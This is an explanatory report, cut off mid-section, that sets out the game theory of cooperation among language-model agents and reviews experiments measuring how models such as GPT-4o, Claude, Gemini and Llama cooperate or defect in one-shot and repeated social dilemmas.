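# How language-model agents cooperate with anonymous strangers and with partners they recognise

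## What separates an anonymous encounter from repeated play with a known partner

A large language model becomes an agent when a program prompts it to make decisions, such as accepting an offer, dividing a budget or choosing a move in a game. Developers now build these agents for trading, purchasing and negotiation, so agents that run on different models and serve different people increasingly deal with one another. Often each could gain at the other's expense. Researchers want to know whether they cooperate anyway, and most experiments use small games, played for points, that economists and biologists devised long before language models existed.

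The experiments range between two extremes. In a one-shot game, two agents play once, with no later round in which to respond. If the game is also anonymous, an agent cannot link its partner to any earlier encounter or record of past actions. At the other extreme, which game theorists call play with a fixed partner, the same two agents meet in every round and each can respond to what the other did before. In between, agents change partners, who may or may not have names the agent recognises and records it can inspect. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes fairly exact predictions for most of these cases, and the experiments are hard to interpret without them.

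### A single round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models a version with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 2, partner 2 | agent 0, partner 3 |
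| **Agent defects** | agent 3, partner 0 | agent 1, partner 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. Against a cooperator it earns 3 points instead of 2, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. If both players reason this way, they earn 1 point each, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A player that cooperates instead of defecting gives up 1 point, and its partner receives 2 more.

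All of this assumes that players care only about points. Tewolde and colleagues therefore instructed every agent to maximise its own total, and labelled the actions A0 and A1 so that the wording would not reveal that the game was a famous one. A language model may still cooperate in a single round because of habits it acquired in training. The prediction of defection is a benchmark for an agent that pursues only points.

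### When the next round makes cooperation pay

Repetition changes the sums. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which comes to five at δ = 0.8. (Some authors turn the quantity round: Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use the chance that the game stops. Others write of a discount factor, which plays the same part in the algebra.)

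Suppose both players follow grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 points in every round that takes place, or 2/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects now collects 3 points at once. From then on the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each later round brings 1 point, so the total is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

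2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the payoff from exploiting a partner minus the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the denominator is the same payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. At δ = 0.25, defecting is worth more, 3.33 points against 2.67, because the game will probably end before the partner can punish the defector.

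Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me or will be able to. Grim trigger is its harshest form. Tit-for-tat, which did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With the payoffs above, it has the same threshold as grim trigger. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 3 points and then 0, instead of 2 in each round, and no longer gains from this once δ reaches 0.5. After a single mistake, two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation, while two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 points a round. Both strategies are forms of conditional cooperation, because they cooperate with partners who cooperate and stop cooperating with those who do not.

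A δ above the 0.5 threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at any δ, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. Above 0.5, an agent has reason to cooperate only if it expects its partner to reciprocate. Researchers cannot work out algebraically what a given language model expects of its partner, so they have to run the games.

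The argument also requires an uncertain ending. If both players know that round ten is the last, defecting in that round carries no penalty, so both should defect. Cooperating in round nine then earns nothing in round ten, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. It requires each player to believe that the other reasons the same way at every step. Defecting in the last round doesn't require that belief, yet when Pal and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B that the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, after cooperating in the first nine.

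### Many partners whom the agent recognises

Real agents rarely deal with only one partner. Suppose N agents are paired at random in each round, and each recognises the others by name and remembers what they have done to it. Each agent permanently defects on anyone who has defected against it and continues to cooperate with everyone else.

A defection still gains 1 point at once. It costs 1 point at every later meeting with the same partner, where each now gets 1 instead of 2. In a large group those meetings are rare. The round that lies t steps ahead takes place with probability δ^t, and the draw then brings back the wronged partner with probability 1/(N − 1). Adding up over all later rounds gives

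δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) expected meetings.

With two agents and δ = 0.8, the formula gives 4 expected meetings, so a defector loses more than it gains. With six agents it gives 0.8. The defector then gains 1 point and expects to lose only 0.8, so recognition alone is not enough to make cooperation the better choice. Cooperation generally requires δ ≥ (N − 1)/N, which means a continuation probability of at least 0.83 for six agents, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. An agent that recognises its partner can still have little to lose by defecting, because it will probably not face that partner again.

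### Records, and help that comes back through others

Now suppose the prompt shows each agent a record of its current partner's past actions. If everyone refuses to cooperate with a partner whose record contains a defection, the defector loses 1 point in every later round, not only when it meets the same partner again. The expected loss is δ/(1 − δ), or 4 points at δ = 0.8, however large the group. The threshold falls back to 0.5, the same as for two fixed partners.

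In indirect reciprocity, I help you because you helped others, or because others will see that I did. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up c points so that a recipient gains a larger number, b. The prisoner's dilemma above is equivalent to both players making this decision at once, with c = 1 and b = 2, and each receiving 1 extra point whatever they choose. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the donation game for language-model agents. Donor and recipient swap roles after each round and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. A recipient can therefore never repay its donor, so any sustained cooperation among self-interested agents has to depend on third parties.

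Zhu and colleagues prove that when everyone can see every past action, cooperation can last if the discount factor δ is at least c/b. A donor who gives loses c now, gains b in the next round when the roles swap, and keeps alternating between the two. A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, because later donors see the refusal. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when δb ≥ c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is again 0.5.

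A record can make a justified refusal look selfish, a problem that private memory avoids. When an agent refuses to help a known defector, the refusal enters its own record, and a stranger who sees only a list of actions cannot tell that it was justified. Tewolde and colleagues address this problem in their proofs with a rule called standing. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who was in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent must know how its partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how theirs had, so the record must include other agents' histories. With this fuller record, players would want to carry out their threats to punish when the time came, a property theorists call subgame perfection. If the record lists only the partner's own rounds, cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on threats that a player might prefer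 not to carry out.

A record of only recent rounds can be enough to deter defection. The main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues showed agents the last three rounds and set δ at 0.8. A defector punished only for the three rounds in which its defection stays visible loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points in expectation, nearly double the 1 point it gained.

### Cooperation among players who cannot tell each other apart

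Zhu and colleagues prove that if only the donor and recipient see the donor's action, universal defection is the only equilibrium of their game, because the donor's choice does not affect how anyone later treats the donor. This result does not carry over to a group of limited size that keeps meeting. Economists had established three decades earlier that in such a group, an act can eventually affect how its author is treated, through people who don't know who started it.

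Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only its own experience. Every player cooperates until it meets a defection, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads until the whole group defects, and that prospect deters players from defecting in the first place.

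In the six-agent case, a defector exploits a cooperator in the round when it first defects. Two players defect in the next round, so the original defector's chance of drawing a cooperator is 0.8. That chance falls to 0.48 in the round after that and then to 0.16, as infected players cause others to defect. At δ = 0.8, the defector can expect about 9.1 points in total, compared with 10 for a player who never defects. The deterrent is therefore large enough that cooperation earns slightly more, even among agents who cannot recognise one another.

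*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) derives a general formula for this threshold. The last column below shows the result for the payoffs used here.

| Agents | Expected later meetings with the same partner at δ = 0.8 | δ needed: names known, private grudges only | δ needed: records open to all | δ needed: anonymous, defection spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
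| 4 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Anonymous players who respond to a defection by defecting against later partners can sustain cooperation at a lower δ than players who know every name but punish only those who defected against them. Deterrence depends on how many later partners will treat a defector worse, so names help only to the extent that they raise that number. Camera and Gioffré also show that the required δ falls further when players see some actions outside their own match, even if they don't learn who took them.

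But one mistaken defection brings down cooperation for the whole group, as Pei (2023) stresses in *Lecture 16*, a set of notes on these theorems. A player who has just been cheated may also prefer to keep cooperating, since each defection spreads defection to one more person whom it might meet later. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, and Pei remarks that this loss must become implausibly large as the group grows. The problem does not arise in the six-agent game at δ = 0.8, where a cheated player who delays defecting for one round loses 1 point and saves less than half a point later.

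Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for a large loss from cooperating with a defector by adding an amnesty. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all players cooperate again whatever happened before. A smaller chance of amnesty deters defection more strongly, while a larger one makes a cheated player more willing to punish, because slowing the spread of defection matters less if it may soon end anyway. Ellison sets the chance so that a player in a fully cooperative group is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once others have started defecting, one more defector makes less difference, so a cheated player strictly prefers to punish. This works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and any group size if players are patient enough.

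Players can also soften the punishment without a public random number, much as the amnesty does. They can divide the rounds into, say, ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on forming the first, and punish a defection only in later rounds of the same game. With the random number, the equilibrium also survives small, independent mistakes.

An amnesty works less well when some players defect every time, because a player who believes there are several of them has little reason to start cooperating again. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) found that even a small share of players committed to one course of action disrupts the mechanisms proposed before theirs. They constructed strategies that restore cooperation when each player can see a few of the partner's past actions. This matters for language models because a mixed population of them may well include one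 that always defects or always cooperates.

These theorems show that anonymous cooperation is possible but not that it is likely, because every player must already be following the same unforgiving rule. *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) reports something similar in human groups, with lasting cooperation in anonymous laboratory economies. For agents, the theorems are mostly a reason to be careful about calling cooperation irrational. An anonymous agent that cooperates in an open-ended game among a few players may be acting sensibly, while one that cooperates in a true one-shot game loses a point and gains nothing.

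### What identity means to an agent that knows only its prompt

Unlike human players, who can remember earlier rounds and see their partners, the agents in these experiments know only what the prompt contains. If a program calls the model afresh for each decision and leaves out the earlier rounds, every partner is a stranger to the agent. The agent can recognise a partner only when the name or handle in the current round also appears in the history above it.

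The prompts differ a good deal in how much they tell the agent about its partner and the game. In their basic experiment, Pal and colleagues describe an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, list the payoffs, and report what each side chose in the previous round. They don't name the partner or give its choices from earlier rounds. In their repeated game, Tewolde and colleagues tell the agent that it is playing with "the same player(s)", that there is an 80% chance of a further round, and what each player chose in the last three rounds. In their version with changing partners, they tell the agent that its opponents will vary, identify the current one by a label such as Agent #10, and list that opponent's recent history. They also tell the agent that later partners will see its action and may take it into account.

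An anonymous encounter and repeated play with a known partner can differ in four settings that an experimenter can vary separately: whether the partner stays the same, whether the partner has a stable name or none, whether the partner's record appears in the prompt, and whether the agent's future partners can see what it does now.

| Design | Partner stays | Stable name | Partner's record in the prompt | Agent's own act visible later |
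|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous one-shot game | no | no | no | no |
| Basic prompt of Pal and colleagues | implied | no | previous round only | implied |
| Repeated game of Tewolde and colleagues | yes | yes | last three rounds, played together | yes, to the same partner |
| Changing partners, Tewolde and colleagues | no | yes | last three rounds, against anyone | yes, to later partners |
| Anonymous matching, Kandori and Ellison | no | no | no, only the player's own past matches | only to the partner of that round |

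A record of partners' past actions lets an agent decide whom to reward or punish, while visibility of its own actions gives it a selfish reason to behave well. In a strictly one-shot game where nobody will see its choice, an agent earns more by defecting, even against a partner with a good record. If it cooperates with well-behaved partners there, it is reciprocating without any incentive to do so. If its actions are visible but it has no records of others, it has a reason to look cooperative but cannot tell which partners deserve cooperation. A stable name has no effect unless the prompt also includes some history under that name. A partner can also stay without the agent recognising it. If a program gives the same partner a new label every round, the agent faces an apparent stranger each time, while the partner remembers everything.

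"Identified" can also mean that the prompt names the partner's model family, for example that the other player is GPT-5 or a copy of the agent itself. This label identifies a type of player rather than a particular individual, and none of the thresholds above depends on it. It can still affect cooperation by changing how the agent expects its partner to play. An agent that believes GPT-5 usually defects has less reason to cooperate with it, and one that believes it is facing its own copy may guess that the copy will choose as it does.

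Experiments seldom change only one setting at a time. The two designs of Tewolde and colleagues come close, since both give the agent names, three rounds of history and a notice that others will see its action. But the fuller version of the changing-partner prompt nests each partner's history inside the next and is much longer than the plain list in the repeated game. If an agent cooperates less under that prompt, the cause may be the changing partners or the harder-to-read history.

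## Single encounters with an anonymous partner

An agent that meets an unknown partner once and cares only about points should defect. The broadest recent test of whether language models do so is the baseline of CoopEval, the benchmark that supplied the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far in this report. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare arrangements that might produce cooperation, such as repeated play or binding contracts. The baseline games have no such arrangement.

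### The one-shot baseline in CoopEval

The experiments covered six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models), the small open model Qwen3-30B, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, by far the oldest. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone cooperated.

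- In the public goods game, three players each hold 1 point and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other, until both reach 2.
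- In the trust game, an investor who has already entrusted 1 point to a partner decides whether to add 4 more. The partner quadruples whatever it holds and chooses, without seeing the investor's decision, whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them.

The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and describes the opponent only as "another player". The agent replies with a probability for each action, and the program draws the action from those probabilities. CoopEval contains more than 50,000 decisions, but most come from the repeated games and other arrangements. Every combination of models played only three times, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages across many pairings.

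The six models' payoffs averaged 0.072 across the games, on a common scale where 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation.

| Game | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Average payoff | Average after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
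| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 4.50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative choice raises the two players' total payoff by 1 point, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices. An average of 1.10 means that agents cooperated about 10% of the time. That is roughly the rate that would result if GPT-4o cooperated a little more than half the time and the other five models never did.

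The models' choices were consistent with this. The five newer models defected in nearly every game, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in about 80% of cases. Its cooperation may have had little to do with goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which it recognised that one action was better whatever the partner did, but still spread its probabilities across actions to "stay unpredictable". Among the models that explained their choices, only Gemini 3 Flash mentioned trust or the common good, and it did so rarely.

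### When better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from a simulation called replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model natural selection. The simulated population starts with equal shares of the six models. At each step, a model's share grows or shrinks according to how much it earns against the current population:

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)

The program then rescales the shares to add up to 1, and repeats this for 1,000 steps. No model changes its behaviour. The simulation represents a market in which users gradually switch to whichever agent earns more.

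A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect. A cooperator earns 2x points on average and a defector earns 2x + 1. Each step cuts the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 10%, so a population that starts half and half has fewer than 1% cooperators after 50 steps. The defectors' average also falls, from 2 points to 1, as the cooperators they exploited disappear.

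The average across the four games fell from 0.072 to 0.021. In three games, the population ended exactly at the payoff for universal defection. The remaining 0.021 comes entirely from the trust game, where the average of 4.50 has a standard error of 0.50, so it is weak evidence that any cooperation survived.

### Earlier models and the effect of reasoning

Models from 2024 and early 2025 often looked more generous than people. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis cited by Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran the game 100 times with each of eight models. They tested an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each developer. A reasoning model is trained to work through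 a problem at length before answering.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Cooperated, out of 100 | Reasoning model | Cooperated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | the same, with extended thinking | 96 |

The OpenAI and Google reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Reasoning barely changed how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, and DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time even without reasoning.

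Such pairs of models can differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. In a four-player public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop occurred by five or six steps. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 58%. In one chain, the model's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not asked it to pursue its own interest.

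Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to give, and that reasoning techniques developed partly for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, make models competitive. They did not test either idea.

### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's study covers many more models, 25 from seven developers. Cooperation rates, averaged over ten cooperation games, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt announced ten rounds with the same player and listed everything that had happened so far, so these are not one-shot rates.

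Of the ten rounds, the first and last partly resemble a single encounter. In the first, the agent has no information about its partner but expects to meet it again. In the last, nobody can respond to what the agent does, but the agent can still reward or punish its partner for the previous nine rounds.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
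| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 apparently cooperated because later rounds made it worthwhile, and stopped when no later rounds remained. Claude Opus 4.6 did not take the ending into account. A high cooperation rate in round 1 is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a stranger it will never meet again.

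The range from 1.5% to 71.5% also overstates how much the models differ, because they did not all face the same opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play one another and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the scripts, once per combination. In the rounds Affonso counted, the partner had just defected 50% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the 16, and 28% of the time for Opus 4.6. The models caused part of that gap themselves, since some scripts retaliate.

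Affonso also reports that OpenAI's models cooperated less over successive generations, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI trend includes only small models and ends with a "nano" version, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Google's rise is also uneven, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 36%.

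### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o behaved very differently in CoopEval and in Li and Shirado's experiments. The payoffs can't be the reason. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The resulting payoffs are exactly 100 times those in CoopEval. In the public goods games of both studies, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in.

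| | Li and Shirado | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate, both defect, exploiter, exploited | 200, 100, 300, 0 | 2, 1, 3, 0 |
| Stated objective | none | maximise own total points |
| Description of the choice | "give" or "keep" points | A0 or A1, with payoffs |
| Later meetings | "uncertain" | not mentioned |
| Reasoning by GPT-4o before the answer | not requested | step by step |
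| Form of the answer | one option | a probability for each action |
| GPT-4o cooperates, prisoner's dilemma | 95% | about half the time |
| GPT-4o contributes, public goods | 96% | about 20% |

Agents may defect because their prompt tells them to maximise their own points, in which case their defection doesn't show what they would do by default. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost throughout in CoopEval but cooperated in 32% of final rounds in Affonso's study, whose sample prompt gives no objective. But Affonso's agents also had a history with their partner, which could explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 defected even without an instruction to maximise their points.

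Step-by-step reasoning alone could account for much of GPT-4o's change. It cut the model's contributions to 33% in Li and Shirado's public goods game, where the prompt gave no objective, and CoopEval's figure of about 20% is not much lower. The word "give" and the hint that the players might meet again could also have encouraged cooperation. None of these studies changed the objective while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Affonso planned tests with different goals in the prompt but did not run them at scale.

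Reasoning does not always make models more selfish, however. Affonso compared three pairs of ordinary and reasoning models and found cooperation rates of 40% and 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29% and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 31% for DeepSeek-V3 against 37% for DeepSeek-R1. Those agents expected further rounds, which gives a careful reasoner grounds to cooperate. But *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Li and Shirado's result even in one-round trials. Without information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time, while the instruction-tuned models, which answer without extended reasoning, cooperated 20% of the time.

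The payoffs in SODE were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, the temptation to defect is as large as in CoopEval and the loss from being exploited is half as large. The smaller loss may encourage cooperation slightly, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups, because both faced the same payoffs.

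Jung and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers set in training. Small models may calculate less reliably than the leading ones, and a miscalculation can look like generosity. But size alone does not predict cooperation. The small Qwen3-30B defected in CoopEval, as did much larger models, and in Affonso's data GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than GPT-5.4.

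Training is the remaining explanation, and the hardest for outsiders to test. Affonso argues that a model's developer is the best predictor of whether it cooperates. This fits the four leading Claude models, whose cooperation rates are all between 69% and 72%, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that newer models without a reasoning mode defect because their developers trained them on text from reasoning models. If so, the gap that Li and Shirado measured would have closed because models without a reasoning mode came to behave like reasoning models, at least when the prompt asks for points.

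### What one choice can show about disposition

If an agent understands the payoffs, knows it will not meet its partner again and still cooperates, it is acting on something other than its own score. Cooperation in a repeated game does not support this inference, as Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in round 10 shows. The inference also fails if the agent has misread the payoffs or is deliberately randomising, as GPT-4o sometimes was, and it is weaker if the prompt leaves future meetings "uncertain".

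Defection is harder to interpret. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, where a model decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner with none, DeepSeek-V3 gave away an average of 49, almost exactly as many as GPT-4o. Yet DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A researcher who had run only one of these games would have judged the model selfish or fair depending on which game it was.

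In a single simultaneous choice, the agent also has no earlier move to respond to, so the result cannot show whether a model that defects would always do so or would return a partner's cooperation. The models in CoopEval cooperated far more when they played every round with the same partner, under the same instruction to maximise their own points.

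## Strategies toward the same partner, tested one model at a time

When two agents cooperate for ten rounds, an observer cannot tell whether either would punish a defection, because neither has defected. One may be reciprocating, while the other would cooperate whatever its partner did. To find the rule an agent follows, researchers test one model at a time and control what its partner appears to do.

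### Five questions that determine a strategy

Pal and colleagues (January 2026) tested models without a partner. They described a repeated prisoner's dilemma to a model and asked for a single decision, either in the opening round or after a given result in the previous round. The previous round has four possible results, so five questions cover every situation that an agent with a one-round memory can face. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. The prompt called the actions L and R and never mentioned cooperation.

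Each model answered each question 50 times. The share of answers choosing L, the cooperative action, was calculated for each question, giving five probabilities. Together they form a memory-one strategy, a rule that sets the chance of cooperating based only on the previous round.

| Model | Opening round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected | Closest known strategy |
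|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | win-stay, lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat |

GPT-4o used grim trigger, in which a defection by either side ends cooperation for good. Claude used forgiver, which punishes an exploiter for exactly one round and then offers cooperation again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. Gemini used a version of win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last action if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1, so it keeps exploiting a partner that keeps cooperating. The standard strategy always returns to cooperation after mutual defection, but Gemini did so only 42% of the time.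 Llama used generous tit-for-tat, which is tit-for-tat that sometimes overlooks a defection. It overlooked 26% of the defections that had exploited it, and no other model overlooked any.

GPT-5 matched Forgiver except after rounds in which it had defected while its partner cooperated. In that situation, GPT-5 cooperated about half the time, Claude and Llama nearly always cooperated, and Gemini and GPT-4o nearly always defected again.

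Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers to one prompt mostly show that the model repeats itself. L also stood for cooperation throughout and came first in the prompt, so a model that favoured the letter L or the first option would look cooperative. The earlier round in each question was invented, so the agent had not chosen to exploit anyone, and a model might behave differently toward a partner it had really played with.

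### Which strategies are equilibria

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. For a memory-one strategy, it is enough to test the 32 strategies with a definite yes or no for each of the five questions. If the game never ends, all five models' strategies are Nash equilibria, but if it has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are.

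The payoffs explain why such a small change matters. An agent that always defects against Forgiver earns 5 points in the first round, 1 while Forgiver punishes it, 5 when Forgiver tries again, and so on. Its average is exactly 3, the same as for steady cooperation. But when the game may stop, the defector comes out slightly ahead because each 5 comes before a 1. The table shows the defector's average per round against three of the strategies. A cooperator earns 3.

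| Chance of stopping after each round | Against Claude's Forgiver | Against GPT-4o's grim trigger | Against Llama's generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 1% | 3.01 | 1.04 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 20% | 3.22 | 1.80 | 3.09 |
| 50% | 3.67 | 3.00 | 3.71 |

GPT-5's strategy treats a constant defector just as Forgiver does, so the first column applies to it too. Gemini's strategy fails for a different reason. It sometimes opens with a defection, so two copies of it lose a little payoff before they settle into cooperation. A partner that always opens by cooperating does slightly better.

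At a 1% chance of stopping, failing the test makes little difference, since a defector gains a hundredth of a point per round. Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-one strategies, and only 2% of them earned more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself, but all of them did when the chance of stopping was 50%.

### Changing how long the game may last

A sensible agent should become less forgiving as the expected game gets shorter. To test this, Pal and colleagues replaced the phrase "several rounds" with a stated stopping probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. These give continuation probabilities δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and average game lengths of 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds.

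Claude gave the same answers at every value. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when given a probability, even 1%, and its answers then stayed the same across the four values, apart from 2 stray choices in 50. Grim trigger happens to be an equilibrium at all four values, though only just at 0.5, where defecting and cooperating give the same payoff.

GPT-5 did adapt. After exploiting its partner, it returned to cooperation 43, 42, 39 and 9 times out of 50 at the four stopping probabilities. Gemini also opened with cooperation less often, but the size of the drop is unclear because the supplement contains two conflicting sets of counts. At a stopping probability of 0.5, Gemini opened cooperatively 10 times in one set and 23 times in the other. GPT-4o's counts after mutual defection differ even more, with 17 in one set and 41 in the other at a probability of 0.01, so they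 support no conclusion about how it adapted.

The two models that adapted in the expected direction did not reach an equilibrium at any of the four values, while Llama reached one without adapting. An agent can use a strategy that is safe for short games without having inferred that the game is short.

In a separate control, the model was told that it would not interact with the other agent again. Payoffs and labels stayed the same.

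| Model | Cooperated in the opening round of "several" | Cooperated in a one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

This is unusually clean evidence that the prospect of meeting the same partner again produces cooperation, because so little else in the prompt changed. Claude, for example, distinguishes games that may continue from games that won't, but treats an expected length of two rounds the same as one of a hundred. Llama's 50 out of 50 may reflect generosity toward a stranger or a bias toward the letter L, and the design cannot separate the two.

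GPT-4o's complete defection here also contrasts with the 95% cooperation that Li and Shirado found with a differently worded prompt.

Pal and colleagues also had each model play one ten-round game with a known end against every model, including itself, for 15 games in all. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated, although they faced the same incentive as in the one-shot control. The difference was that their partners had behaved well for nine rounds. Claude and GPT-4o may have been reciprocating, or they may have continued a pattern without noticing that it no longer benefited them.

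### Raising the price of cooperation

Pal and colleagues also made cooperation steadily more expensive. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection x, exploiting a partner 10 + x, and being the exploited cooperator 0, with x running from 0 to 10. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs the agent x points. Two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation only if

δ ≥ (10 + x − 10)/(10 + x − x) = x/10.

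The game has to last two rounds on average at x = 5 and ten at x = 9. The prompt specified only "several" rounds, so a cautious agent should have become reluctant at high values of x.

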